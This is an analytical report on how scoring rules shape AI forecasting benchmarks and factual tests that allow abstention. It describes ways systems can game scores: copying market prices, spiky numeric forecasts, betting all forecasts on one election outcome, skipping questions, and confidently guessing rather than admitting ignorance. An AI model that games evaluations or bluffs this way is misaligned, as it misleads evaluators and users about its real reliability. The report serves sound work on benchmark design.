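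Two bots in the spring tournament, futuresearch and winstonBot, had average peer scores good enough for the top five, but they answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores, so they finished 41st and 21st. To match the tenth-place bot's total of about 3,750 points, futuresearch would have needed to average 74 points per question answered and winstonBot 27, while the tournament's winner averaged 19.

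Metaculus chose the sum to guard against averages that were high by luck and to encourage bots to answer more questions. Nothing in the results shows that either developer avoided hard questions. Each question was open for an hour and a half, and a new one opened every two hours, so a bot offline for a day could miss twelve. Metaculus's own bots missed some because of service outages and badly formatted answers.

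The choice between summing and averaging scores also affects the comparison with humans. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions that the professionals answered and averaged 23.2, better than six of the ten professionals. By total score it ranked below all ten. If it had kept up its average on the other 28 questions, it would have finished fifth. Its 95% interval runs from 11 to 35, so it may have been lucky, but the finding that nine professionals beat every bot depends partly on counting missed questions as zero.

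A bot can also benefit from skipping a question by accident. Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's stated range. A bot whose forecast is rejected scores zero instead of receiving a huge penalty, unless it submits a valid forecast before the question closes. Metaculus acknowledges that this spares bots the penalty for their worst numeric forecasts. Its website doesn't let humans enter such forecasts either.

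Some developers found a way to gain points on numeric questions without knowing more about the answer. For example, a question might ask how many aircraft a company will deliver, on a scale from 0 to 50 that the platform divides into steps of 0.25. The answer has to be a whole number, so a bot that puts no probability on the fractions can put four times as much on each step that contains a whole number. Metaculus calls the resulting spiky forecast a "porcupine distribution".

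This is not misreporting, since the bot's developer is right that aircraft are delivered only in whole numbers. But human forecasters draw their forecasts by clicking on a screen and can't easily do the same, so the score measures a difference in how forecasts are entered as well as a difference in skill. When Metaculus finds such a question, it converts it to a format that offers everyone only whole numbers.

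### How ForecastBench scores its entrants

ForecastBench gives entrants less choice about which questions to answer. It releases 500 questions every two weeks, and a system must answer at least 95% of them to appear on the leaderboard, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's public data and code. Half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The rest are "dataset questions", which software generates from statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date.

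Systems that enter at different times answer different questions, so the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. For a market question on the main leaderboard, it uses the market's own error:

adjusted score = entrant's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due

Suppose the market price is 80% and an entrant forecasts 70%. The entrant's adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.04 = +0.05 if the event happens and 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An entrant who submits that day's market price always scores zero. Like the Peer score, the adjusted score is still proper. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well entrants did on them.

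In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated with the forecasters' true skill at 0.91, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. An advantage over ordinary scores is unsurprising when entrants answer different questions, but the gap shows how misleading an unadjusted leaderboard could be.

Accounts differ on how ForecastBench fills in the few forecasts an entrant may miss. Karger and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it uses the crowd's forecast on the due date for market questions and 50% for dataset questions. Dominus wrote in August 2026 that it uses 50%, without distinguishing between the two kinds of question. The institute may have changed the rule in between.

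The two rules create opposite incentives on market questions. If the benchmark fills in a blank answer with the crowd's forecast, the adjusted score for that question is zero, so any entrant who usually does worse than the market gains by leaving questions blank. Karger and colleagues recognised that some people would find this rule too generous, but chose it so that entrants wouldn't gain an advantage just by collecting prices from the market websites.

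If the benchmark uses 50% instead, a blank answer to a market question scores 0.25, about 0.17 worse than the market's average Brier score of 0.077 in August 2026. An entrant that left a random 5% of market questions blank would worsen its average by about 0.009, nearly twice the gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. But it could skip questions with prices near 50% with almost no penalty. The coverage requirement limits both strategies.

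### The Brier Index

ForecastBench publishes its results as a Brier Index. It adds the average difficulty of the questions, C, back to an entrant's average adjusted score and then calculates

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score + C))

With C at 0.077, the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 on market questions became an index of 75.6. Cassi's −0.0220 became 76.6.

The index is not quite proper, because the square root rewards variable results. A forecaster certain to get a Brier score of 0.20 has an index of 55.3. A forecaster equally likely to get 0.04 or 0.36 has the same expected Brier score, but an index of either 80 or 40, which averages 60. Extremizing makes results more variable, so a little of it can raise the expected index.

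The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as the number of independent questions grows. If every event has a 70% chance, the best report is 100% with one or two questions, about 72% with ten and about 70.1% with 250. Kučinskas and colleagues added a correction to their announcement of the index in March 2026 that shows the same effect in a graph.

The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score because the institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so a lower average always gives a higher index. Converting each question separately could change the rankings. Suppose three of four events happen. A forecaster who said 100% for all four has an average Brier score of 0.25, and one who said 75% for all four has a better score, 0.19. If the institute converted each question to an index and then averaged, the first would get 75 and the second 62.5.

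Two scoring methods can produce the same rankings but different gaps between scores and different trends over time. In early 2026, the institute extended a straight line through past results to estimate when AI would match superforecasters. Switching from Brier scores to the index moved the estimated date from March to May 2027, even though the underlying data were the same.

The index also changes when C does. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score was the same. It fell because the newer questions were harder for the markets to predict, which raised C by 37%.

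### Did anyone beat the market?

ForecastBench supplies a market price with every market question, taken ten days before forecasts are due, so an entrant can get a respectable score by repeating that price. Dominus calculated that an entrant who always did this would have had a Brier Index of 70.9 in August 2026, and suggested marking this score on the leaderboard as the "copier line".

Dominus then examined 527 entrants that had each answered at least 50 market questions with known outcomes. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

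The correction matters because a test like this wrongly finds an advantage for about one in forty entrants who have none. About 90 entrants were not clearly worse than the market, so chance alone would produce about two apparent winners. The test found two, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017).

Dominus argues that these two should be tested without the correction, because other people had named them before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the beginning, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for doing so well on market questions. Dominus tested the system on largely the same record, so any luck that brought it to the institute's attention would also have helped it pass the test.

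The test compared the 442 entrants with the price on the due date, although Dominus describes them as having lost to the older price they were given. The newer price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. On the leaderboard, 75% of the entries did no better than copying the older price, and 88% did no better than copying the newer one. The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because systems on this leaderboard have tools and can look things up. That standard is fair for a system with web access but harsh for one without it.

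Most of these entrants would have scored better by submitting the market price unchanged. ForecastBench has run its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Without the price, their median index was 51.5, hardly better than the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. The median rose to 68.1 when the models were given the price, still below the 70.9 for submitting it unchanged. A company's specialised system may use the price better.

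### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in whether AI can replace them. It replied to the parity announcement a week later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the institute was comparing constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts.

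The age of the forecasts matters less than this suggests, because ForecastBench compares them with market prices from the same month. The superforecasters' lead over those prices doesn't shrink as time passes. But it was measured on only 57 questions, and it is a fair standard for 2026 only if markets are about as hard to beat now as they were then.

The mix of questions could also have distorted the comparison, since a price near 50% is easier to improve on than one near 0% or 100%. Dominus found that adjusting for this would improve the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

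Good Judgment's point about working conditions is stronger. The Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teams beat individuals, so the 2024 exercise probably understates what superforecasters can do together. FutureEval is a better test in this respect because its professionals had three days for each question, could see and discuss each other's forecasts, and answered the same questions as the bots. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' consistent lead over the bots to support its case. In September, Wilson (2026) reported a much closer result for the spring in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

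The company also objected that the institute had not investigated copying. It noted that the institute had earlier disclosed that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It also cited a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions about as well as the market did. One of those forecasts came with an explanation that the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

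Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters did better than the market before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, because they were 100% sure of a rate cut while the market's probability was in the low 90s. But one correct forecast is little evidence of skill. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by 0.0064 when the event happens.

The institute had already disclosed much of the information its critics used. Karger and colleagues reported that the best-performing models were all given the crowd's forecast. The institute publishes a separate leaderboard for systems that are not given the price, and it said in its July announcement that the results were more consistent with parity than with AI being better. Dominus acknowledges all this and objects mainly to how other people repeat the headline.

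### Why resembling the market doesn't prove copying

A good forecaster will often agree with a market price without having seen it. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where most sensible people would give nearly the same answer. This alone produces a high correlation between forecasts and prices. For example, if half the prices were 2% or 98%, in equal numbers, and the rest were spread evenly from 5% to 95%, a forecaster whose probabilities typically differed from the price by ten points would have a correlation of 0.97 with it.

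On the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.994 means a typical difference of only about four points. GPT-4.5 almost certainly used the market price, since the price was in its prompt and it would be surprising for the model to come that close by independent reasoning. But using the price could mean adjusting it rather than copying it. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

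Exact matches are more suspicious but still ambiguous. One anonymous system high on the leaderboard gave a forecast within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. It may have repeated the price in the question file, looked up a newer one, or researched every question and usually found no reason to disagree with the market. Outsiders can't tell which, because all three would produce the same forecasts and they can't see the system's instructions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* tells teams to give their models whatever information they choose.

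The institute could separate these explanations by giving a system the same question several times with different made-up prices and blocking it from looking up the real one. If raising the price by 20 points raised the forecast by 20 points, the system would be copying the price, whereas a rise of five points would mean it was relying mostly on other evidence. The existing runs with and without a price show how much the price helps the institute's own models, but not how any outside system uses it.

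Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, suggest removing the benefit of copying the crowd's forecast instead of trying to detect copying. They would show every system the crowd's forecast and score only how much the system improves on it. ForecastBench's adjusted score for market questions already works this way. This approach would not measure how well a system forecasts when no market exists, which is when a decision maker would most need its forecast.

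FutureEval hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't copy the people they are competing against. But a bot that can search the web may still find a public prediction market on the same subject.

### Betting every forecast on one election

An AI system can also gamble for first place. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system in September 2024 forecasting political and economic events in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election in November. An honest system would estimate each event's probability under both possible winners and average the two. A system trying to finish first would do better to pick one winner and answer every question as if that result were certain.

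Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win the election, and every question has a 60% chance of a Yes under one winner and 40% under the other. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets an average Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes the first candidate will win says 60% each time. The gambler's expected average is 0.24 if that guess is right and 0.28 if it is wrong, so gambling worsens the expected score from 0.25 to 0.26. But if everyone else is honest, the gambler finishes first about 40% of the time with ten questions and 47% of the time with 250.

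Adding questions therefore makes this gamble more likely to succeed, because a correct guess about the election is then more certain to be enough to win. Luck tends to average out over a long contest when questions are independent, but here one event affects all the answers.

This can distort a leaderboard even if nobody gambles deliberately. If 40 developers enter systems that lean different ways on the election, the winner will probably be one that happened to lean the right way, and its score will exaggerate its skill. A developer who tests many versions of a system on past questions and keeps the best one may overestimate its skill for the same reason.

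Paleka and colleagues don't identify any AI system that has gambled in this way. They say it is unclear whether current systems do, since language models' forecasts on related questions are often inconsistent with each other. Their example of deliberate gambling is the human winner of a contest on the events of 2022, who reported structuring the answers to "maximize my probability of winning". Neither Metaculus's spring report nor Dominus's reanalysis tests for such gambling. Bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey disagreed about whether to extremize their bots' forecasts, but a developer might do that to correct an overly cautious model rather than to gamble.

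An organiser could look for gambling by comparing a system's forecasts. If it gives each candidate a 50% chance but its other forecasts make sense only if a particular candidate has won, it is either gambling or making a mistake. Gambling would be harder to detect if a developer entered two systems and had each assume a different winner, since one of them would be right. Some developers already enter several systems. Preseen had two bots in the spring top ten, and the company Torchcast had three entries at the top of ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July. Nothing suggests that either was gambling, and developers have ordinary reasons to compare versions.

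Paleka and colleagues recommend testing systems over several separate periods, with different starting dates as well as different questions. The 2024 election would then be uncertain in only one period, and a system that gambles would have to guess right about a new event each time. They also suggest reporting how much a system's results vary, much as investors adjust returns for risk.

FutureEval starts a new tournament every few months and gives some related questions less weight. The weighting made little difference in the spring tournament, where the same ten bots would have led without it. But in the comparison with professionals, Metaculus gave every question full weight and calculated the 95% interval as if the questions were independent. If one event influenced many of the answers, the interval should be wider than −4.87 to 2.37.

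## Scoring rules for AI systems that may decline to answer

ForecastBench and FutureEval ask AI systems for probabilities, but most tests of factual knowledge ask for one answer, such as a name or a date. The usual grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Under this grading, guessing never loses. An answer that has probability p of being right has an expected score of

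p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and abstaining scores 0. Since p can't be negative, a guess is always at least as good as abstaining, and it is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday.

Suppose two systems each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, and their best guesses on the other 40 are right a quarter of the time. The first system says "I don't know" 40 times and scores 60. The second guesses and scores about 70, but gives about 30 wrong answers. The second ranks higher, although many people would rather use the first.

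### The case against right-or-wrong grading

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of grading helps explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these mistakes, but it would imitate the text poorly.

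Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist through this stage because developers want high benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. They examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points under its grading instructions, while a fair reply with factual errors could earn 5 or 6.

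Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still pays whenever a search fails to find the answer.

The proof establishes that guessing maximises the score, and the survey is good evidence that the incentive is widespread. But neither measures how many hallucinations the incentive causes. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment that trains the same model under different grading rules, which would be the most direct evidence.

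### Charging for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs λ points and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

So a system that wants the best expected score should answer only if its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score of an answer at 80% confidence |
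|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues use the same formula in reverse. The organiser chooses a confidence target t and charges t/(1 − t) for a mistake. They propose stating both the target and the penalty in the instructions for each question. (They give the penalty for a 75% target as 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.)

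Giving credit for abstaining works as well as penalising wrong answers. If an organiser adds the penalty λ to every score and then divides by 1 + λ, a right answer still earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 3 therefore creates the same incentives as giving three quarters of a point for "I don't know".

Earlier researchers had also penalised wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues note that these researchers rarely told the model how large the penalty was. A system needs the penalty to decide whether to answer. If it is 60% sure, it should answer when the penalty is 1 and abstain when it is 3. Kalai and colleagues also want established benchmarks to adopt penalties, because a few specialised hallucination tests would do little to offset all the benchmarks that reward guessing.

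They call the ability to adjust to the stated target *behavioural calibration*. An organiser can test for it by asking the same questions with several targets. With a target of 90%, a system that judges its own knowledge well should get no more than about 10% of its attempted answers wrong.

School examinations have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. Without a penalty, a candidate has no reason to leave a question blank. On a five-option question, a penalty of a quarter of a point for a wrong answer makes a random guess worth zero on average, so a candidate with no idea loses nothing by leaving it blank. But a candidate who can rule out two options has a one-in-three chance of guessing right and expects to gain a sixth of a point. Cautious candidates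 who leave such questions blank will score lower on average than bolder candidates who know just as much, so the scores partly measure willingness to take risks.

### A fixed score for abstaining keeps a proper rule proper

The same idea works for systems that state probabilities. Suppose an organiser uses the Brier score, where lower is better, and announces that an abstention will score 0.09 whatever happens. A system that believes the probability is p still gets its best expected score for answering, p(1 − p), by reporting p honestly. It should answer rather than abstain if p(1 − p) is below 0.09, which means p is below 10% or above 90%.

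This works for any proper scoring rule, because abstaining is one more possible report with a known score, and adding it can't make a dishonest probability better than an honest one. The organiser loses some information, since an abstention shows only that the system's belief is between 10% and 90%.

However, propriety doesn't determine the penalty for abstaining. With a penalty of 0.25 or more, a system would never gain by abstaining from a yes/no question. With a penalty of 0.01, it would answer only if it was about 99% sure of the outcome. A proper rule can therefore produce far too many abstentions or far too few if the organiser doesn't choose the penalty deliberately.

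As in forecasting contests, gambling can still pay if all that matters is first place on a leaderboard.

### Scores that depend on a system's own record

The threshold is no longer fixed when the value of abstaining depends on how well the system does on other questions. The simplest example is a score that measures accuracy only on the questions attempted. Suppose a system is 95% sure of its answers to 50 questions, 70% sure on another 30 and 30% sure on the last 20. If it answers everything, its expected accuracy is 74.5%. Skipping the last 20 questions raises this to about 86%, and skipping the middle 30 as well raises it to 95%. An answer raises the expected score only if the system's confidence in it is above its average confidence on the other questions it answers. People have the same incentive to skip questions in tournaments that average their scores. If a correct answer instead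 earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point and abstaining always scored 0, the system would do best to answer the first 80 questions.

How a benchmark reports its results can make this measure look more impressive than it is. Hacks/Hackers, a group of journalists and technologists, gives an example in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. GPT-5 declined to answer 13% of one set of questions, so the same answers gave it a score of 55.7% on the full set and 64.3% on the questions it attempted.

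SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, uses a compromise called F1. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, kept this measure when they cleaned up the questions and reduced them to 1,000. F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. If a system attempts A out of N questions and gets c right, this simplifies to

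F1 = 2c / (N + A)

One more attempt adds 1 to A and, on average, p to c. It improves F1 if p is greater than c/(N + A), which is half the system's current F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the first results with an F1 of 55.6%, would gain by answering whenever it was more than about 28% sure. GPT-5 Nano, with an F1 of 14.4%, would gain by answering even when it was only 8% sure. The weaker system therefore has more incentive to guess. Because F1 can't exceed 100%, the threshold can't exceed 50%, so any system can expect to gain by giving an answer that is more likely right than wrong.

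*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, still uses F1 for this test and describes abstention as "neither free nor fatal". This is accurate, but for most systems the confidence above which answering raises the expected F1 score is well below the level at which a user would want an answer.

The company Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" for its knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience. It divides a system's wrong answers by all the questions the system didn't get right:

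hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Answering a question instead of declining it can never lower this rate, because a wrong answer increases the numerator and a right one decreases the denominator. Earlier in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. A low rate is useful to know about, but a model can get one by declining nearly every question.

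The company's overall Intelligence Index combines this rate with accuracy. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. If c is the share of questions a system gets right and h is its hallucination rate, answering one more question raises the index when

p > 1 / (3 − 2c − h)

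This threshold is about 33% for a system with few right answers and few wrong ones, but it can exceed 100%, in which case even a right answer lowers the score. Suppose a system gets 68% of the questions right and 22% wrong, and declines 10%. If it instead answered a tenth of the declined questions, all correctly, its accuracy would rise to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 68.8% to 71.0%, and its contribution to the index would fall from 8.36 points to 8.35. That loss is too small to matter to a developer, but a sensible rule would never penalize a right answer.

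| What the benchmark reports | Answer if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 0% |
| Right minus wrong, as a share of all questions | 50% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | The system's own accuracy on attempted questions |
| F1 | Half the system's own F1 |
| Hallucination rate | No level: answering never improves it |

### Two systems that swap places

AA-Omniscience's main score avoids these problems because its value for abstaining is fixed. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it as

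100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, while a partly right answer or an abstention scores zero. The first version of the test had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and systems could not use web search.

Jackson and colleagues found that, at first, only three of 36 systems scored above zero, so a system that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly, 39% to Claude's 36%, but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same version of the benchmark.

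Artificial Analysis released a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026, with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, so most systems score lower than on the old version. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. But Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

The published figures are enough to work out how these rankings would change with a different penalty. Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions and scored 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 with a hallucination rate of 11%, so it was right on about 59% and wrong on under 5%. The table applies other penalties to the same answers.

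| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

The two models' ranking reverses at a penalty of about 0.54. Someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer Fable 5.1, because a mistake does them little harm and it answers more questions correctly. Someone who loses more from a mistake than they gain from a right answer should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, if their questions resemble those in the test.

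But the table doesn't show how the two systems would score if they knew the penalty. The instructions in the original version told them that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining was better than being wrong, but didn't give a number. A system that took this to mean 90% confidence would have lost points by declining questions on which it was 70% sure. Fable 5.1 might decline far more often if it knew that the penalty for a mistake was 9 points. The next section covers whether models adjust in this way.

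The SimpleQA Verified results contain a similar reversal. Haas and colleagues report that o4-mini answered 23.0% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 Mini only 17.3%. But o4-mini attempted nearly every question and got 73.5% wrong, while GPT-5 Mini got 23.1% wrong. GPT-5 Mini has a slightly higher F1, and it would outscore o4-mini under any penalty above about 0.11 points per wrong answer. With a penalty of 3 points, all 13 systems in those results would have scored below zero, so a program that always declined would have beaten them. However, the systems weren't answering under such a penalty.

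Sometimes the choice of penalty doesn't affect which model scores higher. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models on facts from a knowledge graph, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave accurate descriptions for 38.8% of the questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, so Llama scores higher under any penalty. In the same test, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions. *KGHaluBench* warns that so much abstention can make a model less useful and recommends that models suggest where to find reliable information when they decline.

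Other prominent tests still use plain accuracy as their main result. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of factual questions that models must answer from memory, and all the answers are in Wikipedia. This test is one of a group of four, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall accuracy across the group, at 68.8%. The factual test also reports accuracy on attempted questions, and the two numbers together are more informative than either alone.

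### What counts as an abstention

These scores also depend on whether the grader can recognise an abstention. Haas and colleagues tell the language model that grades SimpleQA Verified to count a reply as not attempted if it lists several possible answers without choosing one. This stops a system from earning a point by listing every plausible name. A reply that expresses doubt but settles on one answer counts as right or wrong like any other. "I think it was James, but I'm not sure" therefore counts as wrong if the answer isn't James, even though it usefully warns the user.

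Grading errors can also raise the expected score from bluffing. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes mark long, incorrect replies as correct, even in mathematics. If the penalty is 1 and the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers, answering has a positive expected score when confidence is above about 44%, instead of 50%. Better grading would restore the intended threshold, and so would a higher penalty if the organiser knew how often the grader was wrong.

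Some tests include unanswerable questions, such as ones that omit necessary information. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes a measure called abstention accuracy, which gives one point for a right answer to an answerable question and one point for declining an unanswerable one. Systems therefore get no credit for admitting ignorance on an answerable question. Suppose a system thinks there is a 30% chance that its answer is right and a 10% chance that the question is unanswerable. Answering has an expected score of 0.3 and abstaining 0.1, so the system should answer, even though it will probably be wrong.

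A test made up entirely of unanswerable questions has the opposite fault. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) used 100 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, withheld the supporting information and counted every abstention as correct, so a program that always abstained would score 100%. The paper also ran a 50-question test that included some answerable questions. On that test, its method for making models abstain led GPT-4o to decline 10% of the answerable questions. A test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions to detect both unnecessary abstentions and answers given when the model should have abstained.

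### Asking for a probability every time

An organiser can avoid choosing a penalty by asking for an answer and a probability on every question. Users can then ignore any answer whose stated probability is lower than they require. Artificial Analysis asks for a confidence score with each answer in HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, but its reported score is the share of right answers. Results for the original exam also included a calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that most models had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025.

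Calibration error would be a poor target by itself. A system that gets 30% of the questions right can have perfect calibration by stating 30% confidence every time, which doesn't help the user decide which answers to trust. If the Brier score is applied to the stated confidence instead, a system can get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer, such as naming Mars as the capital of France, and stating 0% confidence in it.

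Subtracting the Brier score from the ordinary point for a right answer solves both problems. If q is the stated probability, the score is

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer

−q² for a wrong answer

A system that assigns its answer a probability p of being right maximizes its expected score by reporting p, which gives an expected score of p². Since p² rises with p, the system should also choose the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. The birthday guess has an expected score of almost zero, so guessing is harmless when the system reports its low confidence.

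This score is closely related to the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose. Multiplying their scores at target t by 1 − t leaves the incentives unchanged and gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. A system with confidence q will answer at every target below q. Its average score over all targets from 0% to 100% is q − q²/2 if it is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong, which is half the score above. Asking for one probability therefore gives an honest system the same incentives as asking the question at every possible target.

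The two approaches suit different tasks. A probability gives more information about a short factual answer, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it can sound unnatural in conversation. They also note that a long reply may contain many claims with different chances of being right. With a stated target, a system can leave out the details it doubts. If asked for a birthday, it might say "sometime in autumn" because it is 90% sure of the season but not of the date. A benchmark would have to give the vaguer answer some credit to encourage this. AA-Omniscience gives a partly right answer zero, the same score as "I don't know".

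## Which lessons hold when AI systems can abstain

Lessons from human forecasting tournaments apply unevenly to AI systems because a scoring rule can affect an AI system's answers in more ways. In a tournament, the person entering the probabilities responds to the rule. With an AI system, the model may answer differently when a prompt announces the rule, training under the rule can change the model itself, and the developer can take the rule into account when deciding which version to submit.

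| Lesson from forecasting contests | What it depends on | With AI systems that can abstain |
|---|---|---|
| A proper score makes honesty the best strategy | The forecaster responds to the score | Holds fairly well in training, but poorly when a prompt only announces the rule |
| A prize for first place rewards risk | Someone can choose a riskier entry | Holds, because the developer can choose |
| Question choice is hard to separate from skill | Nobody can make volunteers answer | Largely avoidable, because a grader can require an answer |
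| The top score is partly luck | Many close rivals and a limited number of questions | Holds, with one source of luck removed |
| Copying the crowd earns points | Entrants can see the crowd's forecast | Doesn't apply to tests of what a model remembers |

### Announcing the penalty in the prompt

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested their proposal to announce the penalty for wrong answers on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked the 4,326 SimpleQA questions without mentioning the scoring, then asked them again with a line stating how much credit an abstention would earn. Credits of 50%, 75% and 90% are equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer.

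All four models abstained more as the credit rose. Announcing a penalty of 1 raised the average score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude and from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini. But the models still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them.

In other experiments, models barely responded to penalties for wrong answers. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions, with announced penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, although at a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM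 Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found no significant change in the models' stated confidence or their decisions to answer. At high penalties, discarding the answers in which the models stated too little confidence would have improved their scores greatly, so their stated confidence was a useful guide to their reliability, even though their decisions to answer didn't reflect it.

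The type of question may explain some of the disagreement. It may be easier for a model to detect that it lacks an obscure fact than to detect a flaw in its own reasoning.

Even when abstention rises, the size of the penalty may not be the reason. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four small open models, each at three stages of training, on 500 short factual questions. With an announced threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

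Three other wordings of the 75% rule produced abstention rates of 10%, 24% and 35%. Asking the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from multiple-choice questions. According to Moon, they also found that an instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty. To test whether a model follows a threshold, an organiser therefore has to vary the number while keeping the wording the same.

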